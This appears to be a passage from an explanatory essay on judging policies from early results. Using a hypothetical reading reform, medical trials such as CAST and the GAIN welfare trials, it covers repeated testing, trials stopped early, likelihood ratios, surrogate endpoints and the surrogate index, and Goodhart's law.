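"No significant effect" can mean that a policy does nothing, or that the study was too small to detect what it does. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, helps distinguish the two. In the Camden trial, the 95% interval ran from a 6 percentage point cut in readmissions to a 7.6 point rise. The trial therefore gives strong evidence against anything like a 38-point improvement, but the programme may still have cut readmissions by two or three points.

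The problem is worse early on if a policy's effect grows with time. Suppose the reading reform raises scores by one point in its first year and by another point each year after that. Suppose also that chance alone typically moves the measured gap between reform schools and the others by two points (its standard error). After one year, a reform that is on course has only a 7% chance of showing a statistically significant gain, compared with 2.5% for a useless one. A critic will therefore probably be able to say after a year that the reform has shown no significant gain, whether or not it works. The lack of a significant gain counts heavily against the reform only later, such as after six years, when the true gain would be six points and a working reform would show a significant gain 85% of the time.

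### Looking again and again

Ribicoff and his officials made claims about the death toll at least four times in a year. Had they tested the figures for statistical significance each time, they would have run into a problem familiar from clinical trials. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time when a treatment has no effect. If researchers test the data repeatedly as they come in and stop at the first significant result, they give chance several opportunities to mislead them. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how much the risk grows, and how strict each test would have to be to bring it back to 5%:

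| Number of looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive, testing at 5% each time | Level each test must meet to keep the overall chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five separate experiments would give at least one false positive 23% of the time. The risk is lower, 14%, for five looks at one experiment, because each look includes the data from earlier ones and so tends to give the same result. But someone who keeps looking forever is certain to find a significant difference eventually, even if there is no real effect.

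Pocock's example was a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, which he analysed as if the researchers had planned five looks at the data. At the first look, 21% of patients on the first combination and 45% on the second had responded. By the third, the rates were almost equal, at 45% and 47%. At the fifth, the second combination had a large enough lead to pass an ordinary 5% test, but not the stricter 1.58% level that five looks require. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

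Other corrections require much stronger evidence early in a trial than at the end. For example, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care, set significance thresholds of 0.15% after 90 deaths, 1.81% after 180 and 4.37% after 270. This method, named after the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming, leaves the final test almost as easy to pass as it would be without the earlier looks. The two extra looks raised the number of patients needed only from 546 to 560.

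Both methods require researchers to plan in advance when they will check the results. Newer methods give an interval that is wider but stays valid however often anyone checks it. Kawato (2026), in *Adaptive experiments with observational data*, builds one for long-term effects estimated from early outcomes. An experimenter can check it after every new participant, from a starting point fixed beforehand, and stop once it excludes zero. The guarantee covers only sampling error, and it depends on the early outcomes being a sound guide to the later one.

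Governments rarely apply any such correction. Officials see new figures every month or quarter for a dozen indicators and many regions, and they can choose which to announce and when. Nobody can correct for an unknown number of looks at the data, so it helps to fix the review date and the main indicator before the policy starts. Campbell proposed that politicians commit to solving a problem rather than to a particular solution, and promise to switch to policy B if policy A has brought no significant improvement after five years.

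### What happens when trials stop early

A government that extends a pilot scheme to the whole country as soon as the results look good is acting much like doctors who stop a trial early because the treatment seems to work. Both are most likely to make that decision when chance has made the policy or treatment look more effective than it is.

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that stopped early because the treatment appeared to work with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that did not. On average, the relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the relative risk was 0.8 in the other trials, a 20% reduction in risk, it would typically be 0.57 in the stopped trials, a 43% reduction.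 The gap was largest where fewer than 500 patients had suffered the bad outcome. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the other trials showed no significant benefit.

The statisticians Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes objected in a letter to *JAMA* that this comparison sorts trials by their results. Trials with high early results stop and the rest continue, so the two groups are bound to differ. This is a good objection to the figure of 0.71, but Bassler's team replied that the ratio was still 0.85 when they compared the stopped trials with the average of all trials, including the stopped ones. At that ratio, a 20% reduction would still look like a 32% one.

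A simulation avoids the dispute because its designers know the true effects. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials of imaginary drugs, half of them useless and 5% harmful. Among the trials that stopped early, the true benefit was typically about two-thirds of the apparent one, but fewer than 1% of these trials involved a harmful drug. The size of the overestimate depended mainly on how many events (such as heart attacks or strokes) researchers had seen, and it took about 250 events to keep it below five percentage points. In large trials that stopped early, the overestimate was only about two points.

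Real cancer trials have a better record than these averages suggest. *Equipoise lost in pancreatic cancer* (2026) cites a review of 18 American trials that stopped early for good results. In 17 of them, the effect at the final analysis was similar to the early result or only modestly smaller. But early evidence can be exaggerated even when no trial is stopped early. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID-19 Treatment Outcomes* (2026) reports that small trials made treatments look better than large ones did, especially if they came out before the first large trial.

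An official who sees a striking early gain should therefore expect the true effect to be smaller, but usually in the same direction. However, the imaginary drugs had the same effect throughout each trial, so the finding that harmful drugs were seldom mistaken for helpful ones doesn't apply to a policy that helps at first and does harm later.

### What the good news tells apart

Even if the reading reform passes all these tests, or people have at least allowed for its weaknesses, they still need to know how much the good news shows about the long run. That depends on how likely the same news would have been if the reform were going to fail.

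The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If a dog barks on 90% of the nights when there is a burglar and on 10% of other nights, a bark has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of a burglar. Multiplying the odds before the evidence (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

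If a burglar comes on one night in a thousand, the odds that there is one after a bark are about 9 to 999, a probability of less than 1%. The prior matters as much as the evidence, and for policies the prior has to come largely from base rates.

Now take three hypotheses about the reading reform. It may bring lasting success, it may have no effect, or it may bring an early gain that later reverses. Suppose their prior probabilities are 20%, 60% and 20%. Good early news is 80% likely under lasting success and 80% likely under a later reversal. It is 30% likely even if the reform does nothing, because of trends, regression to the mean and selective announcements. Multiplying each prior by the chance of good news gives 0.16, 0.18 and 0.16, which add up to 0.50. Dividing by that total gives the new probabilities:

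| Hypothesis | Before the news | Chance of good early news | After the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting success | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| No effect | 60% | 30% | 36% |
| Early gain, then reversal | 20% | 80% | 32% |

The minister can correctly say that the news makes lasting success more likely, but her opponents can correctly reply that it also makes an eventual reversal more likely, by the same factor. The likelihood ratio is 2.7 for either outcome against "no effect" and 1 between the two outcomes. The news is therefore evidence against "no effect", but it doesn't help us tell lasting success from reversal.

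Better evidence that the reform caused the gain can raise the probability of lasting success, but never above 50%. If a lottery cut the chance of good news from a useless reform to 5%, the probability of "no effect" would drop to 9%, and the other two hypotheses would rise to about 46% each. If officials instead looked at so many figures that a useless reform would yield good news 60% of the time, the probability of lasting success would reach only 24%.

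A second year of good news usually adds less evidence than the first. A useless reform has a 30% chance of good news in its first year, but if a national trend produced that news, the same trend will probably produce more in the second. Someone who multiplies the odds that the reform works by 2.7 after every good report will therefore soon become too confident.

Early results help to distinguish lasting success from eventual reversal only to the extent that the two hypotheses predict different things about the early years. For instance, sceptics might expect a reversal because teachers have drilled pupils in the format of the test. If so, pupils should do better on the familiar test but not on one they have never seen. If a gain on the unfamiliar test is 70% likely under lasting success and 20% likely under reversal, finding one would favour lasting success by 3.5 to 1. Giving pupils an unfamiliar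 test once would then help more to decide between the two hypotheses than collecting several more years of the same scores.

The Connecticut figures are an example of evidence that becomes useful only when the hypotheses predict different results. Deaths were likely to fall in 1956 whether the crackdown worked or 1955 had simply been a bad year, so the fall was weak evidence of success, although Governor Ribicoff declared victory without waiting for later figures. The next three years provided better evidence, because regression to the mean gives no reason for Connecticut to keep improving relative to its neighbours. It did keep improving, and the gap widened steadily, while deaths in Rhode Island crept back up. Campbell and Ross took this as support for a real effect, though the statistical tests were borderline and they found "no unequivocal proof".

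### Nothing bad has happened yet

People often defend a risky policy by citing its clean record, which can be weak evidence that the policy is safe. Suppose critics of a banking reform say that it has raised the risk of a crisis to 3% a year, while its defenders put the risk at 1%. Ten years pass without a crisis. The chance of this is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, if the defenders are right, and 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, if the critics are. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so someone who first thought both sides equally likely to be right should now give the defenders a 55% chance. It would take about 113 years without a crisis for the ratio to reach ten to one in the defenders' favour.

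Ten quiet years can rule out only very high risks. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the formula for patients in a small trial, and it works equally well for years if the risk is constant and the years are independent. After *n* years without the event, the highest yearly risk that the record cannot exclude at the 95% level is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

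A policy with a 26% risk of disaster every year would still have a 5% chance of getting through ten years without one. Perhaps nobody thinks the risk is close to that high, but if so, they have reasons other than the ten years without a disaster.

When an event has not occurred in *n* observations, and *n* is more than about 30, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate at roughly 3/*n*. If 50 countries had each gone ten years without a crisis after the same reform, the limit would be 3/500, or 0.6% a year. But the calculation treats every country and every year as a separate test, and one worldwide boom could have prevented crises in all 50.

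A clean record is also weak evidence of safety if nobody searched thoroughly for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. For a policy, near misses are often more useful to look for than disasters because they are more common. Suppose there are normally ten emergency rescues that prevent a banking crisis for every crisis that happens. The critics would then expect a rescue in about 30% of years and the defenders in about 10%. Ten years without a rescue would favour the defenders by about 12 to 1.

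When an event is rare, seeing it happen is also much more informative than not seeing it. A single crisis in the ten years would favour the critics by about 2.5 to 1, far more than a decade without one favours their opponents.

Some harms cannot appear early. If a government promises pensions without setting money aside, and the first payments fall due in year fifteen, it cannot have missed a payment by year ten. Ten years without a missed payment are certain whether the scheme is sound or bankrupt, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the record is no evidence either way. Whether the scheme is sound has to be judged from its accounts.

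### So far it is failing

The same tests apply to claims that a policy is failing. Scores that fall after a reform may have been falling already, and regression to the mean can make a good policy look bad. If a ministry pilots a reform in the schools with last year's best results, those schools will probably do worse this year even if the reform does no harm. And opponents who look at enough figures will find one that has got worse.

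An early setback is weak evidence that a policy will fail if a successful policy would have had the same setback. For example, the early rise in hospital admissions under Sure Start would have been strong evidence against it only if such a rise were much more likely under a programme that was going to fail than under one that was going to succeed.

The absence of an early gain can be stronger evidence, if the gain should have been visible by then. In the earlier example, a working reading reform would add one point a year, and the standard error was two points. After one year, a finding of no significant gain is only 1.05 times as likely if the reform is useless as if it works. After six years, it is about 6.5 times as likely.

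It is often quicker to check the first step by which the policy is supposed to work. What Works Growth's *How to Evaluate* describes a hypothetical trial in which colleges tell new students what they could earn after different courses, in the hope of producing more engineers. The number of engineers will take years to change, but the students choose their courses within weeks, take their exams within months and move on to a job or further study after about a year. If the information doesn't affect which courses they choose, how they do in them or where they go next, it is unlikely to produce more engineers, and there is little reason to pay for another year of the scheme. This reasoning holds only if the trial is large enough to detect such effects and the scheme has no other way of working.

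*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning medical trials, distinguishes between stopping a trial for benefit, for harm and for futility. Futility means that an important effect is unlikely to emerge even if the trial continues. Futility is a better test of a disappointing policy than whether its effect is statistically significant yet. A programme with a small, uncertain gain after two years may be worth continuing. It probably isn't if the confidence interval already excludes any gain large enough to repay its cost, unless there is a specific reason to expect the effect to grow.

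### When an early result is decisive

A small, early result can settle a question if it would be almost impossible under every hypothesis but one. In a letter about Bassler's findings, the cancer researchers Edward Korn, Boris Freidlin and Margaret Mooney gave the example of a trial of radiotherapy combined with chemotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus, which stopped recruiting after only 90 patients. After three years, 30% of the patients who received the combination were alive, compared with none of those who received a single treatment. After five years the figures were 26% and none. A gap that large was very unlikely to be due to chance. The trial also measured survival itself, so nobody had to guess whether an early indicator would predict the outcome that mattered. And the comparison group could not catch up later, unlike the comparison children in Tennessee.

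Some policies can clearly fail long before their full term is up. If a fishing quota is meant to preserve a stock of cod for fifty years and the stock has collapsed by year three, we already know that the policy has missed its goal, although it may still be unclear whether the quota was to blame.

Early success is rarely conclusive for a policy like the reading reform. Suppose its supporters say beforehand that earnings will rise only if pupils are at least five points ahead at age eight. If a large trial then finds a gap of zero, give or take one point, that refutes their claim that the reform will raise earnings. They could still hope for a benefit by some other route, as happened in Boston, but that would be a new claim that needs its own evidence. If the trial finds a gap of eight points, the reform has passed a test it could have failed, but no score at age eight can rule out the possibility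 that its pupils will lose their lead by age sixteen.

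## When can an early indicator stand in for the final outcome?

A reading lead at age eight has some value in itself, but the reform's supporters promised higher earnings at 30. If they count the lead as evidence for that promise, they are using it as a surrogate for earnings. They will probably argue that children who read well at eight tend to earn more as adults. That correlation is not enough, because an indicator can predict an outcome without affecting it, as a barometer predicts rain. The reform could therefore raise reading scores without raising earnings.

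Children who read well may earn more as adults because well-off parents help their children with both. Lessons that raise reading scores might then leave earnings unchanged. The lessons may also affect earnings in other ways, such as by taking time away from mathematics. And people may act on the scores. If the schools that lost the lottery see their pupils falling behind and hire tutors, the reading gap at age eight will lead to an overestimate of the earnings gap at 30.

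Cancer researchers meet the same three problems, which *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* lists as confounding, direct effects of the treatment, and changes of treatment prompted by the surrogate. The article quotes a well-known warning by Thomas Fleming and David DeMets that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". It adds that indicators usually predict how individual patients will fare, but less often predict how a treatment will affect the final outcome. Patients whose tumours shrink may well outlive patients whose tumours grow, yet a drug that shrinks more tumours than its rival may not keep more people alive. A surrogate can be used to judge a policy only if policies that improve the indicator more also improve the final outcome more.

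### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to be like for this to work. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he wanted an indicator for which a test of whether the treatment had any effect would also be a valid test for the final outcome. His main condition is that once we know someone's surrogate, knowing whether they received the treatment adds nothing to our prediction of their outcome. Write *W* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate, *Y* for the final outcome and *X* for a person's background before the treatment, which later versions of the condition include. Then

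$$Y \perp W \mid S, X,$$

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". It follows that treated and untreated people with the same surrogate and background have the same expected outcome:

$$E[Y \mid S, X, W = 1] = E[Y \mid S, X, W = 0].$$

Two pupils from similar homes both score 510 at age eight, one at a school that won the lottery and one at a school that lost. If the score is a valid surrogate, both can expect the same earnings at 30. The condition fails if the first pupil can expect to earn more, perhaps because working in a small group also taught her to speak up, or less, perhaps because her teacher coached her for the test.

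Prentice also required the surrogate to predict the outcome, which is much easier to satisfy. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of whether eye scans could serve as surrogates for brain disease, calls the main condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Small departures from it may do little damage. Large ones can turn a benefit into a harm, as a simple formula shows. If *a* is the policy's effect on the indicator, *b* is the effect of one unit of the indicator on the outcome, and *d* is the policy's effect by every other route, then

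$$\text{effect on the outcome} = ab + d.$$

Suppose, again using invented figures, that the reform raises reading scores by eight points and each point adds 0.2% to earnings, for a gain of 1.6%. If the lost mathematics lessons reduce earnings by 2.5%, the reform lowers earnings by 0.9% overall while raising reading scores. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the true outcome, even though the two are positively associated.

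### Better heart rhythms and more deaths

The best-known example is a set of drugs for people who had survived a heart attack. Survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. Its investigators first gave them to 2,309 patients and, for 75% of the patients, found a drug that suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, so everyone who received a drug in the main trial had already responded to one.

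According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial's first publication, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped giving both drugs. Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate effects, but a fuller count in 1991 was similar, with 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

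The 1991 count also shows that the harm would have been hard to notice without a placebo group. Fainting, angina, heart failure and new non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. A doctor watching for these milder warning signs would have seen little wrong, and a monitor would have shown a steadier heartbeat. The investigators could not explain why the drugs killed people, so nobody could have estimated *d* beforehand, and the trial found it only by counting deaths.

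Cancer drugs provide evidence on how often an early indicator correctly predicts the final outcome. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had an accelerated pathway that lets companies sell a drug based on a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, while they run further trials to confirm the benefit. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) followed 90 such approvals from 2012 to 2020, each for a particular drug and cancer. By November 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 of them and no survival benefit for 30. The effect on survival was still unknown for the other 33, in some cases because the trials had no comparison group or the results were not yet mature. The surrogate had therefore correctly pointed to longer survival in slightly less than half of the 57 cases with a known result.

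"No survival benefit" here means no statistically significant one, so some of the 30 may still extend life slightly. Some drugs may also improve patients' lives without extending them. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, 34 of 102 confirmatory trials found a significant change in survival, and 14 of the 35 that reported on quality of life found a significant result on that measure. Naci and colleagues estimated that only four of the 90 approvals led to patients losing some months or years of life.

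Waiting for survival data would also have harmed some patients. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave older Americans on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, about 76,000 extra years of life. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of those years. Regulators relying on surrogates approved a few very good drugs along with many that did not extend life, and they could not reliably tell from the surrogates which were which.

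### The surrogate index

One indicator rarely captures everything that a policy does, so economists have tried combining several. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method that most later work builds on. It needs two datasets. The experimental dataset records each person's early indicators and whether they received the policy, but not the final outcome, which hasn't happened yet. The observational dataset covers other people, usually from an earlier period, and records the same early indicators and the final outcome. It need not record whether anyone received the policy. Both datasets can also include people's background.

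The calculation has three steps:

1. In the observational data, fit a model that predicts the final outcome from the early indicators and background.
2. Use the model to predict the final outcome of each person in the experiment. The prediction is that person's surrogate index.
3. Compare the average index of those who received the policy with the average of those who did not.

If the model is linear, the estimate is the policy's effect on each indicator, multiplied by that indicator's weight in the regression and added up:

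$$\hat{\tau} = \hat{\gamma}_1 \hat{\tau}_1 + \hat{\gamma}_2 \hat{\tau}_2 + \dots$$

Suppose the reading reform raises reading scores by eight points and mathematics scores by two. In records of an earlier generation, among children with the same mathematics score, each extra point in reading is associated with 0.2% higher earnings at age 30. Among children with the same reading score, each extra point in mathematics is associated with 0.3% higher earnings. The index therefore predicts an earnings gain of 8 × 0.2% + 2 × 0.3% = 2.2%, less than the 3% needed to cover the cost of the lessons.

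An analyst who had only reading scores would have reached a different conclusion. Children who read well also tend to be good at mathematics, so when mathematics scores are left out, each extra point in reading might go with 0.4% higher earnings in the old records. An eight-point gain would then predict 3.2% higher earnings, and the reform would appear to pay for itself. That prediction is too high because the reform raises reading without raising mathematics by the amount that usually goes with it.

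The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same background, who received the policy is unrelated to how they would have fared without it. Assigning the policy by lottery guarantees this. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition applied to all the indicators together, so the policy must affect the final outcome only through them. Comparability means that the same early indicators predict the same final outcome in both datasets. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability as two versions of one requirement, that the link between early and late outcomes stays the same. For surrogacy, it must hold with and without the policy, and for comparability, in both the old data and the new.

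Comparability is harder to believe over longer horizons. Records that link reading at eight to earnings at 30 describe people who were eight at least 22 years ago, and employers may have valued reading differently when those people started work.

Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions, taken together, have no implications we could test with the two datasets, because nobody in either dataset has both a recorded treatment and a recorded final outcome. A larger lottery would not help. *Identification of Long-Term Treatment Effects via Temporal Links, Observational, and Experimental Data* (Obradović, 2025) shows that a short-term experiment adds nothing to what we can infer about long-term effects unless we also assume something about how early and late outcomes are linked.

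### Predicting nine years of employment

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a programme whose long-term results were already known. In the late 1980s, California ran randomised trials of Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), which helped welfare recipients find work. Riverside County's version urged people to take any job they could get, and its effect was large at first but then faded. Averaged over nine years, it raised the quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

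The economists set aside Riverside's later results and tested how well they could have predicted them. Their experimental dataset covered Riverside's 5,445 participants and controls. For the observational dataset, they used 13,725 people from the trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and removed the record of who had been in the programme. The early indicators were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in each quarter.

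| Quarters of data used | Average gain so far | Nine-year gain predicted by the index | Part of the gain that the early data miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | −0.4 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | −0.5 |

*All gains are in percentage points of employment. The actual nine-year gain was 6.4.*

Someone who assumed after six quarters that the gain so far would last would have predicted 11.7 points, nearly twice the true figure. Technology companies often use this kind of shortcut, sometimes with a conversion factor. Sigerson and colleagues call it an "autosurrogate". The index came to 6.1 points. The model gave Riverside's early lead less weight because, in the other three counties, having a job early on only partly predicted having one years later.

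The nine-year average includes the six quarters used in the index, which makes the test easier. Those quarters contribute about 2 of the 6.4 points. Over the remaining thirty quarters, the true gain averaged about 5.3 points and the index implies about 5.0, so the prediction was also good for the period it had to forecast. But this was a prediction of later employment from early employment. Predicting adult earnings from a reading test is harder because the two are much less alike.

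With only one quarter of data, the index predicted a gain of 1.1 points, which was further from the truth than the raw gain of 4.9. The last column of the table shows why. It gives the difference in nine-year employment between participants and controls with the same early record and background, which should be zero if surrogacy holds. The early data missed 5.2 points of the effect after one quarter and 0.4 after six, and the latter is too small to distinguish from zero. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) uses different methods on the GAIN data, and its errors also shrink as it adds quarters.

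The comparability assumption failed its test even with six quarters of data. The employment rate over the nine years was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early record. The index may still have estimated the program's effect well because an error of the same size for everyone cancels out when we compare participants with controls. The error would not have cancelled if early jobs had been more likely to lead to later work in Riverside than in Los Angeles.

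Athey and colleagues could run these checks only because they had the nine-year results. An official in 1990 would not have known how many quarters of employment data were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of surrogate indices that have matched late results in several studies. If six quarters of data proved enough for many job-training programmes, evaluators of the next one could rely on six quarters with some confidence. One success would not justify that confidence, because, as *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out, an index with no error in one trial may still fail in others. The paper argues for studying how an index's errors vary across many trials.

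### Nine trials in poor countries

The economists Bernard, Lee and Wang took nine large, long-running randomised trials in development economics and compared each trial's actual long-run effects with those a surrogate index would have predicted. They repeated the comparison with different indicators, prediction methods and observational data.

With every method, the index tended to underestimate positive long-run effects, by 0.05 standard deviations on average. That error is small for a programme with large effects but serious for a modest one such as Sure Start, whose entire effect on exam results at sixteen was about that size.

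The economists think the error probably arose because the indicators left out some of the programmes' benefits. If a programme improves health, savings and confidence, but the early survey asks only about health and savings, the index misses any benefit that comes through confidence. They also suspect that the prediction models contributed, because such models tend to understate how much people's later outcomes differ. Simpler programmes seemed to have smaller errors, which fits the first explanation, though the evidence is only suggestive. Models that predicted the outcome more accurately in the observational data did not produce smaller errors, so an analyst can't judge a surrogate index by how well it fits those data. It remains unclear from the trials whether the error grows with the time between the indicators and the outcome.

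The index was also much less noisy than the late results, with standard errors 52% as large on average. Getting the same reduction in an ordinary trial would take nearly four times as many participants. If the bias were always exactly 0.05, the index would typically be closer to the truth than the late result in any simple two-group trial with fewer than about 1,200 people. The advantage is smaller than this suggests because the bias varies and nobody knows it in advance.

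Bernard, Lee and Wang suggest reading the index as a reasonable lower bound on the long-run effect. That is fair if the routes it misses are helpful, as they mostly seem to have been in these nine trials, but CAST showed that they can be harmful. Hidden common causes can also push the estimate too high. If conscientious children both read well and earn more, and the records don't measure conscientiousness, the model will attribute some of the effect of conscientiousness to reading. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this can happen even when the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early outcomes. A website change that raised engagement could then appear to improve long-term retention when it actually drove users away.

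### Allowing for broken assumptions

*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that effects that bypass the surrogate are common. The most cautious way to allow for them is to drop the surrogacy assumption altogether, but this leaves a wide range of possible effects. With six quarters of GAIN data, Athey and colleagues could then conclude only that the effect on employment was between −18.6 and +12.4 points. When they dropped the comparability assumption instead, the range was −7.6 to +19.4 points.

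The range is more useful if an analyst can limit the size of the violation. Suppose the analyst assumes that, among pupils with the same early scores and background, the reform changes average earnings by no more than 1% in either direction. If the other assumptions hold, a result in *The Surrogate Index* implies that the true effect is within one percentage point of the index, apart from sampling error. The reading reform's 2.2% becomes a range from 1.2% to 3.2%. The reform needs 3% to repay its cost, so it probably falls short but might not. This conclusion depends on whether 1% is a reasonable limit, which teachers and economists can discuss without running a regression.

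Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026) develop a more flexible version in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*. The treatment and the final outcome may still be linked among people with the same indicators and background. They describe this link with a copula, a function that captures how two quantities move together separately from how each is distributed. Surrogacy is the special case with no such link. If analysts know the copula, they get a single estimate; otherwise they get a range. Fan and colleagues apply the method to an anti-poverty programme in Pakistan and conclude that such checks are important.

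Another approach uses whatever final outcomes have already come in. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) compares a benchmark estimate that doesn't assume surrogacy with several estimates that do. The method penalizes each candidate estimate for its noise and for differing from the benchmark by more than chance would explain, then picks the one with the smallest total penalty. In simulations with three possible surrogates, two of which were invalid even though the treatment affected them, it chose the valid one most often.

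This method works best when a surrogate is either valid or badly wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that moderate violations are hard to tell from noise. The method also needs final outcomes for at least some people in the study. It could help in 2051 if tax records were missing for a third of the pupils, but not in 2030, when nobody in the reading trial has adult earnings to serve as a benchmark.

### When an indicator becomes a target

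The weights in a surrogate index usually come from data on people who weren't being rewarded for their scores. Once a ministry judges schools by an indicator, teachers have a reason to raise it in the quickest way they can, and it may no longer predict the final outcome as well as it did. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, or Campbell's law, after the Campbell who studied the Connecticut speeding crackdown.

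Athey and colleagues illustrate the problem with advertising. When advertisements are informative, people who click on them are often interested in the product, so clicks predict purchases. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying. An analyst who applies the old relationship between clicks and purchases to the clickbait advertisement will overestimate its sales.

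The same thing could happen to the reading reform. Suppose five of the eight points gained in reading come from drilling pupils in the format of the test, and drilling does nothing for earnings. The index still predicts a 2.2% gain in earnings, because its weights come from a generation that wasn't drilled. The real gain is 3 × 0.2% + 2 × 0.3% = 1.2%. Further analysis of the two datasets would not reveal the mistake, but giving pupils a reading test in an unfamiliar format probably would.

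Using several indicators gives some protection against gaming. Athey and colleagues suggest measuring the time people spend on the advertiser's website as well as the number of clicks, and using more than one test to limit teaching to the test. This works only while the extra indicators are harder to fake than the first one. If a ministry publishes its index of indicators and pays schools according to it, teachers will learn which parts are easiest to raise.

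Making an early indicator a target can also weaken the incentive to measure the final outcome. A company that can win full approval for a cancer drug by showing that it shrinks tumours has less reason to find out whether patients live longer. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports on a study of 385 US cancer drug approvals. The share based mainly on survival fell from 40% in 2006–2010 to 18.7% in 2021–2025, while the share based on response rate, the proportion of patients whose tumours shrink, rose from 10% to 42.6%. Most recent approvals based on surrogates (early indicators such as response rate) were regular ones, which don't carry the accelerated pathway's requirement for a confirmatory trial. These figures don't show that any company manipulated a response rate.

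### Choosing an indicator

Before relying on an early indicator, an evaluator should be able to describe the causal path from the policy to the indicator and on to the final outcome. For GAIN, the path is short, because a job this year brings experience and contacts that help someone keep working. The path for the reading reform is longer. Children who read better at eight would have to follow their other lessons more easily, leave school with better results and find better-paid work. Evaluators can check each of these steps as the pupils grow up. It is just as important to list the ways the policy could affect the final outcome that the indicator doesn't capture, such as through the lost mathematics lessons.

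A plausible path from the early indicator to the final outcome isn't enough. The heart drugs in CAST had one, and so did aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that won accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain. Liu and colleagues note that two large trials had produced conflicting results on whether aducanumab helped patients.

The best evidence comes from past policies whose effects on both the indicator and the final outcome are known. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* summarises an international guideline for drug trials that calls for this kind of evidence, as well as biological plausibility and a correlation among patients. According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care judges a surrogate,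 or early indicator, by the correlation across trials between effects on the surrogate and effects on the final outcome. It treats the surrogate as highly reliable if the 95% confidence interval for this correlation lies entirely at or above 0.85, and as invalid if the interval lies entirely at or below 0.70.

Social policy can hardly ever meet that standard. Even if the correlation across past trials were 0.9, about 86 equally weighted trials would be needed to bring the lower end of the confidence interval up to 0.85. With nine trials, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 0.98. Someone evaluating a school reform will usually have a handful of past cases at best, and should give more weight to those that resemble the new policy. Boston's preschools raised college attendance without any detectable gain in test scores, so someone evaluating a preschool has good reason not to rely on test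 scores alone.

The indicator should also be hard to improve without improving the final outcome. If the indicator is a test score, for example, an evaluator can consider how a headteacher would raise it if her job depended on it. If she would drill pupils on last year's paper, an independent body should set a new test each year and give it to a random sample of pupils. Measures that matter to the people a policy affects, such as whether they have a job, are harder to inflate than test scores, although even an employment rate can rise because an agency pushes people into jobs that last a month.

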